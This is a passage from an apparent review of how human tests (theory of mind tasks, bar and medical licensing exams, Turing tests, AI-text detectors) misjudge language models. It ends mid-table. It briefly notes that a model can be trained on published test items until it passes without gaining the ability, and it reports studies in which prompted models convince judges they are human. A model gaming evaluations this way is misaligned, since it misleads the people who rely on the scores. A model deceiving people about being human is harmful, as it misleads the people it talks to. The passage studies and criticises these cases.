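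Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement about models comes from two meanings of "having" theory of mind. It can mean giving the same answers as people or, in a stronger sense, reaching those answers through the same kind of computation. Standard tests provide evidence about the answers. Researchers alter the test items to try to learn about the computation, which Hu and colleagues consider more important.

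In the mirror test, a child or animal with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. Touching its own forehead is supposed to show that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detected a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test might still be useful for children.

Altered items do not completely solve this problem, because a developer can train a model on published alterations until it passes them, without changing how it handles anything else. Researchers then need more elaborate alterations, which may require more memory, vocabulary or knowledge of physics. Hu and colleagues recommend stating these extra requirements, adding controls for them, and testing people instead of assuming they would get everything right.

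### Language statistics and internal mechanisms

Trott and colleagues gave the same passages to 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They measured whether each model assigned a higher probability to the old or the new location as the end of the final sentence. Only 14 models (34%) responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move. The best model scored 74.5% and the average was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models generally did better. The sample included families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 but left out the leading closed models, so the results don't show what the strongest systems can do.

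The experiment also tested whether exposure to language could explain how people reason about beliefs. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (2026) explains that if the probabilities a language model gives to words fully predict people's answers, people could in principle have learned the skill from language alone. If what the character saw still affects people's answers after researchers allow for those probabilities, something else is probably involved. What the character saw did still affect people's answers, whichever of the 41 models the researchers used.

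Language statistics could explain a different effect. Both people and models were more likely to choose the old location when the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the", even though John had seen the same things in both versions. The word "thinks" may hint that John is wrong.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked inside models as the models answered simpler questions. In a typical text, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is really red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what color Anna believes the cup is and "red" when asked what color it really is.

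The researchers designed their questions to catch two shortcuts. They varied the order of the sentences so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour, and mentioned two colours so that it couldn't succeed by copying the only one. The second precaution mattered for a small model with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On questions about what one character thinks another believes, it scored 94% when the text mentioned one colour and 28% when it mentioned two, so it would have wrongly passed a test that used only the easier version.

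Steele and colleagues looked for where larger models stored the colour by copying a small part of a model's internal activity from one text to another. If the first text was about a red cup and the second about a blue one, copying this part changed the second answer to "red". It changed answers about Anna's belief as well as answers about reality. A separate part, active at the point of the question, determined whether the model reported Anna's belief or reality. Copying that part switched the answer between the two without bringing in the colour from the other text.

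The models could also work out a character's belief from what the character had seen. Changing which events the character saw changed the models' answers in 99% of cases. Memorised answers cannot easily explain this result, and test scores cannot provide this kind of evidence about computation. However, the experiments used a few simple sentence patterns and mostly models with about 7 billion parameters. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the mechanism amounts to having beliefs or understanding them, and they did not compare it with the human brain.

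They also gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 questions about what a character would believe after seeing one event but not another, and neither model made a mistake. GPT-4 seemed to miss a similar inference with the transparent container, though in these questions the text stated outright what the character had seen.

### Acting on what others believe

A test can also be altered to require an action instead of an answer. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) placed models in a text game in which objects move between containers while characters enter and leave the room. At the end, someone has to name what is in a container and earns a point for their team if they are right. Before that, the player can give up half a point to tell somebody what is in a container or to ask somebody, or can do nothing and lose no points. Telling a teammate is worthwhile if the teammate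 missed a change, but it wastes half a point if the teammate already knows.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to act without writing out any reasoning. The most recent ones matched people at judging what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising that they themselves might have missed something. When they could reason in writing first, the best models were nearly perfect on both tasks.

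In a follow-up, six models correctly answered a Sally-Anne question about the same scenes 99.7% of the time without writing out their reasoning. But models in these follow-up experiments averaged 64% when they had to act according to whether a teammate's belief was true or false. They averaged 97% when the text listed what each character knew, which shows they could follow the rules of the game. Results from the Sally-Anne question alone would have exaggerated how well the models could use what others believed.

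Ackerman didn't use Ullman's stories, so these results don't show whether recent models would still be misled by the label on a transparent bag. The human comparison is also limited because the ten participants came from online groups interested in AI alignment, and Ackerman suspects they were more intelligent and attentive than most people. Their results show that the game was playable, but they don't show how many ordinary people would fail it.

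*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaced stories with repeated games against an opponent. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked the player's choices and anticipated how the player would respond to its own choices. To do well over 150 rounds, the player had to predict an opponent whose behavior kept changing.

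Some models also received a prompt that told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

| Player | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to predict first | 27.8 |
| People | about 27.2 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek, told to predict first | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told to predict first | 22.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 |

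The payoffs of GPT-5 and of GPT-4.1 with the prompt were not significantly different from people's, and all the others were lower. Without the prompt, DeepSeek chose to work in 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 5%, a pattern the employer could exploit, compared with 34% for both people and GPT-5. Adding one instruction raised GPT-4.1's payoff to the human level, so its low payoff without the instruction did not show that it was incapable of playing well.

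The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned about the player to different depths. For the models, the researchers replaced the move names with the letters J, Q and Z, because models tend to favour some of the usual words. GPT-5 won more than people did against every opponent. Its results improved as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's got slightly worse. People adapted well to the simplest opponent, partly to the middle one, and not to the deepest.

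These results are evidence against treating every pass as imitation. The best move depends on what a particular opponent has been doing, so a memorised answer to a familiar story doesn't help, and a player with a fixed habit loses. Like GPT-5, DeepSeek had learned from large amounts of human writing, but it did worse as its opponents became more sophisticated, so fluency with language was not enough. GPT-5 must have used the history of the game to choose its moves.

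GPT-5 may not have thought about its opponent as a person would. Sohail and colleagues fitted mathematical models of strategy to the choices made in rock-paper-scissors. A model with several layers of reasoning about what the opponent will do fitted GPT-5's choices best, but a different model fitted people's choices best. A simple program that looked for patterns in the opponent's recent moves might also win many rounds. Running one as a no-ability baseline would show how much of the score depends on modelling the opponent's reasoning.

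The games were also harder for people in ways that have little to do with understanding others. Models could see a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to rely on memory and choose within three or four seconds. If passing had required adapting to the deepest opponent, the typical participant would have failed, perhaps only because of a poor memory for moves. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would be stronger if people had the same record, or if models faced equivalent limits.

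## Professional examinations compared with performance in practice

A professional examination leads to a job, so researchers can compare a test-taker's score with how well they do the work. In medicine, researchers have found models that answer exam questions well but are little help to members of the public. In law, official results show that many experienced lawyers fail a bar examination.

### What a licence certifies

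Most American states have licensed lawyers with the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes. Candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions in six hours, write six essays in three hours, and complete two practical tasks in another three hours (Martínez, 2024, *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*).

Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman argue that a two-day written exam cannot test whether someone can counsel clients, investigate facts, research new issues or negotiate. But a law graduate who passes has usually spent years in law school and will often start work under experienced lawyers. They can also hold a conversation, notice that a client is upset and ask what happened next. Examiners can leave these abilities out because nearly every human candidate has them. We can't tell from a model's passing score whether it has them too.

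Even for people, the evidence that bar scores predict good work is limited. The Bar Examiner's *The Testing Column* defends the exam with an analysis of what lawyers do and with correlations between bar scores and law school grades. Grades come largely from other exams, so the correlations mostly show that people who do well on one exam do well on another. Researchers in Nevada compared new lawyers' bar scores with ratings of their work from supervisors, peers and judges, and found almost no relationship. However, they had no ratings for people who failed, because those people never became lawyers. The exam might therefore keep out incompetent candidates even if its scores do little to predict how well those who pass will work.

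Examiners are changing the exams partly in response to such criticism. UC Law SF (2025) reports that Nevada will replace the national multiple-choice bar exam with a more practical three-part system in February 2027. According to ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026), ten jurisdictions were due in July 2026 to adopt a new national exam that puts more weight on lawyering skills and less on memorisation.

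### Who fails

People with no legal or medical training should fail these exams, so trained candidates are a better check on whether the exams are too strict. The bar results below come from NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026), and the results for the three steps of the US medical licensing exam come from USMLE's *Performance Data*.

| Examination and candidates | Passed at first attempt | Passed on a repeat attempt |
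|---|---|---|
| Bar, New York, July 2026 | 76% | 25% |
| Bar, California, July 2026 | 65% | 14% |
| Medical Step 1, US MD schools, 2025 | 93% | 71% |
| Medical Step 1, non-US schools, 2025 | 75% | 54% |
| Medical Step 2 (clinical knowledge), US MD schools, 2024–25 | 98% | 70% |
| Medical Step 3, US MD schools, 2025 | 96% | 77% |

Nearly all graduates of American MD schools pass each step of the medical licensing exam, so it is unlike a creativity test that only 4 in 100 people would pass. More trained candidates fail the bar exam, and some of those failures depend on where they take it. In July 2026, the pass mark on the Uniform Bar Examination was 260 in Minnesota, 266 in New York and 270 in Texas. Someone who scored 265 would have passed in Minnesota but failed in New York and Texas.

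Competent practitioners who would fail a resit are the clearest candidates for false exclusions, but lawyers seldom resit, so the evidence is thin. California provides some. Lawyers who have been in good standing for at least four years in another American jurisdiction can qualify there by taking only the written part of the state's exam. According to the State Bar of California's *State Bar Announces July 2025 Bar Exam Results*, 43.4% of them passed, after 48.9% in July 2024 and 47.8% in July 2023. The State Bar of California's *State Bar Announces February 2026 Bar Exam Results* gives a pass rate of 57.0%. (The rate was 84.1% in February 2025, but the State Bar had adjusted scores after technical problems.)

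Roughly half of these lawyers failed an exam that is supposed to show readiness to practise law. Many of the failures are probably false exclusions, though good standing means only that a lawyer has kept a licence, not that they are good at the job. Some may have had little time to study while working, and some may have been retaking the exam after failing it before. The July 2025 figure is based on only about 380 people.

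Friedman (2022), in *Do We Need a Bar Exam . . . ?*, notes that a poll for the NCBE found strong public support for a bar exam but included no question about re-examining all lawyers regularly. If the California results are any guide, many lawyers whose clients have no complaint would fail such a re-examination.

### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Newspapers and legal scholars repeated the figure, but Martínez could not tell from OpenAI's technical report how the company had calculated it. It may have come from the researchers who ran the simulation, who wrote in a footnote to an early draft that GPT-4's score would approach the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam.

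The NCBE does not publish percentiles for the UBE, so people estimated them from charts for a similar exam in Illinois. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile, and GPT-4 had scored 298. But most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than other candidates. Martínez compared GPT-4 with three other groups.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
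|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | – | – |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

(Martínez gives both figures for the whole exam among candidates who passed.)

Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, both among first-time candidates and among those who passed, and estimated the average and spread from official data. Removing the people who failed lowers GPT-4's percentile so much because they all scored below it. Suppose 62 of 100 first-time candidates score below GPT-4, and 30 of those fail. Among the 70 who pass, 32 score below GPT-4, which puts it at about the 46th percentile.

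Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as saying that first-time candidates are the fairest comparison, or people who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. The researchers who ran the original simulation rejected the lower estimate, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

These percentiles don't affect whether GPT-4 passed. Martínez reproduced its multiple-choice score of 158 but questioned how the original researchers had marked the written part, which they scored at 140. GPT-4 needed 112 on the written part to reach 270, the highest pass mark for the UBE in July 2026. It would have fallen below that mark only if the researchers had scored the written part more than 28 points too high.

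It is less clear what the pass shows about legal ability. Martínez points out that people take the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 had trained on so much text that it was in effect taking an open-book exam. The exam also covers general principles rather than any particular state's law, so even a person who passes may not know the rules that apply to a client's case.

### How later models score

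Later models have come close to full marks on medical exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models on 793 questions from the Japanese national exams of 2019 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2%, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%, and the differences were not significant. Gemini still got 93.2% of the difficult questions right. The other three did worse on questions with images.

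Results on legal exams depend more on the format. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scorers, on average, on all four Indian exams with fixed answers. But when five graders marked three written papers for lawyers who want to file cases in India's Supreme Court, all five gave the human answers a higher total than Gemini's, by 9 to 50 marks. Gemini did best on the advocacy and ethics paper, where three of the five graders put it ahead.

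*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared eight models with 42 students on essay questions from the Thai bar exam, which has a conventional pass mark of 15 out of 30. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, and the other five scored between 8 and 12. Three models therefore passed, although the paper reports only two. Fifteen students (36%) passed.

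Most of the trained people who took the Thai exam failed it, while several models passed. The scores alone can't establish that either result was wrong, but they show that a model's success on one country's multiple-choice exam is a poor guide to its performance on another country's essay exam.

### Changing the medical questions

A model might recognise the right answer to a multiple-choice exam question without working through the case. To test this, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used set based on medical licensing exams, and replaced each correct answer with "none of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions, and six models answered those 68 in both their original and altered forms.

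| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

The drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o are uncertain because the paper's table and text give different figures. The table gives the figures above, which The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* repeats. The text gives drops of 34 points for Claude, 37 for Gemini and 26 for GPT-4o, and PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* uses the text's figures for Claude and GPT-4o.

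Bedi and colleagues reason that a model that understood the cases should have done equally well on both versions, because the medicine was the same. But the altered questions are also harder because they require more certainty. An exam usually asks for the best of the listed answers, so a candidate who prefers reassurance to a scan can choose correctly without being sure that a scan would be wrong. To choose "none of the other answers", the candidate has to be confident that every other option is wrong.

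Doctors might lose marks for the same reason. Bedi and colleagues did not give the questions to people, so we don't know how much of the 9-point or the 38-point drop doctors would share. The models can still be compared with each other, since all six faced the same extra demand. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two they class as reasoning models, lost the least. All six models are now old, but Mancoridis and Hitzig's experiment with rewritten multiple-choice questions suggests that some newer models may still do worse on this format.

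Removing the answer options makes an exam question more like what happens in a clinic. In *Green Shielding* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, answered 949 diagnosis questions from MedQA without options and got 59.9% right. On MedXpertQA, a harder set, it got 19.3%. People would presumably score lower without options too, because they could no longer guess or rule answers out.

### A trial with members of the public

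The most direct comparison of exam performance with use is an Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

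Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each model in turn.

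| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o playing a patient, with a model's help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Members of the public, with a model's help | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group, which used web search, chose the right course of action about as often as the people with chatbots. It had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, even though the chatbots could name one 95% of the time on their own.

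The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with users, well below their rate when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that the user's first message left out information the model needed in 16 of them. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16 conversations.

Participants then had to decide which suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. The conditions in participants' final answers were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly more often than the models' suggestions.

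Some mistakes came from the models themselves. When two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling Australia's emergency number.

Exam scores poorly predicted how well people did when using the models. The researchers tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark. For several combinations of model and scenario, the model scored over 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored under 20%. Conversations with a simulated patient also predicted people's results poorly. In 26 of 30 combinations, the simulated patient chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas real people varied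 much more.

The gap in naming conditions may be somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to be right, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

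### What failure in use shows

When a model passes an exam but fails in use, the failure is evidence that it never had the ability only if someone with the ability would have succeeded under the same conditions. Bean and colleagues varied the conditions but kept the models the same, which makes it possible to check some of the other explanations for the failure.

One explanation for the weaker results in practice is that people use the models poorly. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, at least 26 percentage points more often than real people did with the same models. Experts can use AI poorly too. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

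Conversation also seems to lose information. Even when GPT-4o played the patient, the result was 34 points below what the models achieved with the whole scenario. Neither explanation implies that the models lacked medical knowledge, which they used successfully when they had all the facts.

The exam passes may therefore be correct as judgments of medical knowledge, but they look more like false admissions when used to judge fitness to advise the public. That job includes asking about symptoms that patients haven't mentioned, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

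The models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, even though they were given the whole scenario and didn't have to rely on a user to describe it. This suggests that they were much worse at judging urgency than at naming conditions. But no separate group of doctors answered the same question, so we can't say how far below a typical doctor they were.

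Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested models without involving patients, giving them cases in stages, as a doctor would receive them. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that all the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4, reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But more than 80% of the time they failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far.

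This looks inconsistent with the Oxford trial, where models alone nearly always named a relevant condition. The results probably differ because naming one relevant condition was enough in the Oxford trial, whereas a good differential diagnosis has to cover the serious possibilities. The seriousness of the 80% failure rate depends on how often doctors would also fall short of the answer key.

Missing information explains some of the errors. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*, most models were more accurate when they also received laboratory results and images. Newer models generally did better. On the researchers' overall measure, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 64%, while Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored 78%.

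Access to a tool does not guarantee better results. In the Oxford trial, Command R+ could search the internet, but when working alone it named a relevant condition less often (90.8%) than GPT-4o (94.7%) or Llama 3 (99.2%).

EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* summarises a study in *Nature Medicine* in which three general-purpose models did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two specialised tools for clinicians.

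| System | Licensing exam questions | Realistic health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 97.4% | 79.3% |
| GPT | below Gemini, above both tools | 88.0% |
| Claude | below Gemini, above both tools | 77.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate | 88.4% | 61.3% |

The general models also beat both tools on real questions from physicians. These results are evidence that such models can do more than pass exams, although the comparison was with other software and not with doctors. They also show that an exam is a poor way to compare systems once they all score highly on it. The best and worst systems were 9 points apart on the exam questions but 27 points apart in the conversations, where the model that led on the exam did not lead.

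The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* argues that a good bar score predicts a competent lawyer when the candidate is human, but that for AI the exam "measures only performance on the test itself". In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, Melanie Mitchell says more cautiously that benchmark scores may not correspond to real-world performance in AI as they do in people. Mitchell's claim fits the evidence better. The Nevada results suggest that the bar exam predicts less about human lawyers than the Sydney article assumes, and the models that did best on the medical exam questions also gave physicians better answers than the specialised tools did.

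The Oxford trial had no group of participants who typed their symptoms to a doctor. If such a group had named a relevant condition 90% of the time, most of the failure would be due to the models, perhaps because they asked too few questions or explained their advice badly. If the group had managed only 40%, most of the failure would be due to the participants or to the limits of getting medical advice by typing.

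## Tests that ask whether the respondent is human

When a test asks whether a respondent is human, researchers know which test-takers are people, so they can directly count false exclusions (people judged to be machines) and false admissions (machines judged to be people). They can seldom be as sure who is creative or who would make a good lawyer.

### Turing's imitation game

The best-known test of this kind comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which describes a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version most researchers now use, a person and a machine each have to convince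 the interrogator that they are human.

Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way very unlike a person's and so play the imitation game badly, just as slow and inaccurate arithmetic would expose a man who pretended to be a machine. He said this wouldn't matter if a machine played well, so he was treating success in the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. In one of his sample exchanges, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gives an answer 100 too low.

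### An expert taken for a machine

In November 1991, the Computer Museum in Boston hosted a contest billed as the first real Turing test, with a prize established by the manufacturer Hugh Loebner. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the contest. Shieber was one of the referees, as was Block, who devised the lookup machine. The ten judges, all members of the public, talked to each of eight respondents for about seven minutes. Six of the respondents were programs and two were people, and each kept to a single topic. The judges ranked the respondents from least to most human and drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people.

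Cynthia Clay talked about Shakespeare, and three judges mistook her for a computer, although the contest's organiser counted only two. One judge reasoned that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

Five of the ten judges mistook the winning program for a person. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so a nonsensical reply could pass as whimsy. Shieber compares it to PARRY, an earlier program that played a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read PARRY's conversations did no better than chance at telling it from real patients, perhaps because they expected paranoid patients to give irrelevant answers.

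The judges mistook a program for a person in 8 of 60 verdicts. The rules may have caused some of these mistakes. The organisers had told the judges that at least two respondents were human, and equipment failures left only two humans. A judge who called one of them, Clay, a computer therefore had to call at least one program human to follow the instructions.

### Judging one respondent at a time

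In a two-party test, the judge talks to one respondent and decides whether it is a person or a machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports such a test, run on a public website. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes a follow-up controlled experiment with 500 people. Conversations in both lasted up to five minutes.

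Both experiments included ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows fixed rules, such as responding to keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. It is a no-ability baseline because its rules give it no understanding of the conversation.

| Respondent | Judged human, 2023 | Judged human, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 49.7% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 50% |
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% |

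(The 2023 figures for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are for the most successful set of instructions. With the least successful, GPT-4 passed in only 6% of 18 games.)

In the 2024 experiment, judges called real people human 67% of the time, so about a third of the people failed. They called ELIZA human 22% of the time and GPT-4 54% of the time. Youden's index, the rate for people minus the rate for the machine, was 0.45 against ELIZA and 0.13 against GPT-4. The judges were poor at telling GPT-4 from people, but they still called people human more often than GPT-4.

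Some people on the public website pretended to be machines for fun, which would lower the human pass rate. But people did no better in the controlled experiment, where they were told to persuade the judge that they were human. Jones and Bergen think the main cause is what judges expect of machines. Judges can easily recognise a person when machines are poor, but as they come to expect more of machines, they should mistake more people for machines. A person could then pass one year and fail a few years later without having changed.

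ELIZA's passes may have a similar explanation. Some judges in the 2023 experiment thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI model.

Judges can also interpret the same clue in opposite ways. In the 2024 experiment, one judge was completely confident that GPT-4 was human because it seemed to take a while to look up Addis Ababa. Another was completely confident that a real person was a machine, partly because the answers were slow.

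### Choosing between a person and a machine

A three-party test is closer to Turing's game. The judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person. Because the judge picks only one, the percentages of times the judge picks the machine and the person add up to 100%, and 50% means the judge picks them equally often. Each wrong choice falsely excludes a person and falsely admits a machine.

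Jones and Bergen first reported results from this design in 2025. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a replication with longer conversations. Jones and Bergen told some models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They told the others little more than to convince the judge that they were human.

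| Machine | Conversation | Judges picked the machine | Judges picked the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 5 minutes | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with persona | 5 minutes | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 5 minutes | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 minutes | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 5 minutes | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-5, with persona | 15 minutes | 59% | 41% |
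| Llama 3.1 405B, with persona | 15 minutes | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% | 83% |

Youden's index for the test against GPT-4.5 with the persona is 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46, nearly as low as the −0.50 in the invented example at the start. Judges would have identified the person more often if they had picked whichever respondent seemed less human.

Judges had to reject one respondent even when both seemed human, so the 27% does not measure how many people seemed human. People's success also depended heavily on which machine they faced. Judges picked people from the same two groups, psychology students and online workers, over ELIZA 77% of the time.

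A machine can beat people at seeming human because judges compare each respondent with the judges' own idea of a person. Jones and Bergen point out that if two real people competed, one might match that idea better and win more often. They add that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang.

In these experiments, a model passes if judges are not significantly better than chance at picking the person. Careless judges or too few games could also produce a pass. Including ELIZA provides a check, because judges picked the person over ELIZA about three-quarters of the time, so they could notice a difference.

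Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish without such a baseline. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. But of the judges' 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong, and three were too unsure to count. With so few verdicts, the judges' true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. Their judgements after each answer are better evidence that they performed close to chance, with 66 correct, 70 wrong and 42 undecided.

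### What judges go by

Judges pay more attention to how respondents write than to what they know. In the 2024 experiment, 43% of the reasons judges gave concerned linguistic style, such as spelling and tone, 24% social or emotional qualities, and 10% knowledge and reasoning. In the five-minute three-party games, judges tested knowledge or reasoning 12% of the time and made small talk 61% of the time.

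One of the most accurate reasons for judging a respondent human in those games was that they did not know something. That judge in 1991 may have been right that vast knowledge suggests a machine, but a judge who follows this rule can mistake human experts for machines.

Sixteen judges in Finland made 23 judgements in which they treated colloquial language as a sign of a human. Two of these judgements were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. Yet language had been the most accurate clue in earlier games, in which people posed as members of a social group they did not belong to. A clue that exposes human impostors can therefore mislead judges about a language model, much as an exam designed around human misunderstandings can fail to detect a model's misunderstandings.

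Using AI models as judges doesn't necessarily help. In *Human or Machine?*, a 2026 study of spoken conversation, human judges were right 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45%. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several models labeled most of the conversations human, whether the speaker was a person or a machine.

### Seeming human and being intelligent

Every win by GPT-4.5 is a false positive if the test is meant to show that a respondent is a person, but the same wins may be correct if it is meant to show that the respondent can converse in a way that seems human. Bergen favours something like the second interpretation, saying of the test in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness."

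If the game is treated as a test of intelligence, losing is poor evidence that a respondent lacks it, because the people who lost to GPT-4.5 were intelligent. But we can't call GPT-4.5's wins false admissions without first establishing that GPT-4.5 is not intelligent, and the game can't establish that. Chen and colleagues' case for general intelligence also relies on other evidence.

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without the persona and 73% with it. This is a reason not to read the win rate as a measure of intelligence, because the persona instructions changed how the model presented itself but presumably did not double its intelligence.

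### Detectors of machine-written text

A detector is a program that estimates whether a text came from a language model. Teachers can use one to check whether a student wrote an essay, and companies can use one to check whether a customer wrote a review. Flagging human writing as machine-written is a false exclusion, and missing a machine-written text is a false admission.

Early detectors of AI-generated text often flagged the work of non-native English writers by mistake. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), using 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven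 flagged 18 of them.

Many detectors relied on *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text's words. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does writing with a limited vocabulary. That is a construct-irrelevant difficulty, because a small vocabulary doesn't make the writer less human. When Liang and colleagues used ChatGPT to simplify the wording of the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. This fits their explanation that limited vocabulary triggers the detectors, although ChatGPT's editing may itself have triggered some of the flags.

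Later evaluations found much lower error rates in some commercial tools. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero with the open-source detector RoBERTa. The Decoder reported that Pangram made almost no errors in either direction on medium and long texts, and that the other two commercial tools flagged at most 1% of longer human texts. Open-source detection misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's research brief on the study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). Chicago Booth reported that the commercial tools were less accurate on passages under 50 words.

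Epoch AI, a research group, also tested the three commercial tools on human writing and on text that models produced from short, simple prompts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a test of two of the tools on human writing and the output of recent models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a much larger test of Pangram 4 on web pages from a control period, when hardly any should have been machine-written.

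| Evaluation | Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
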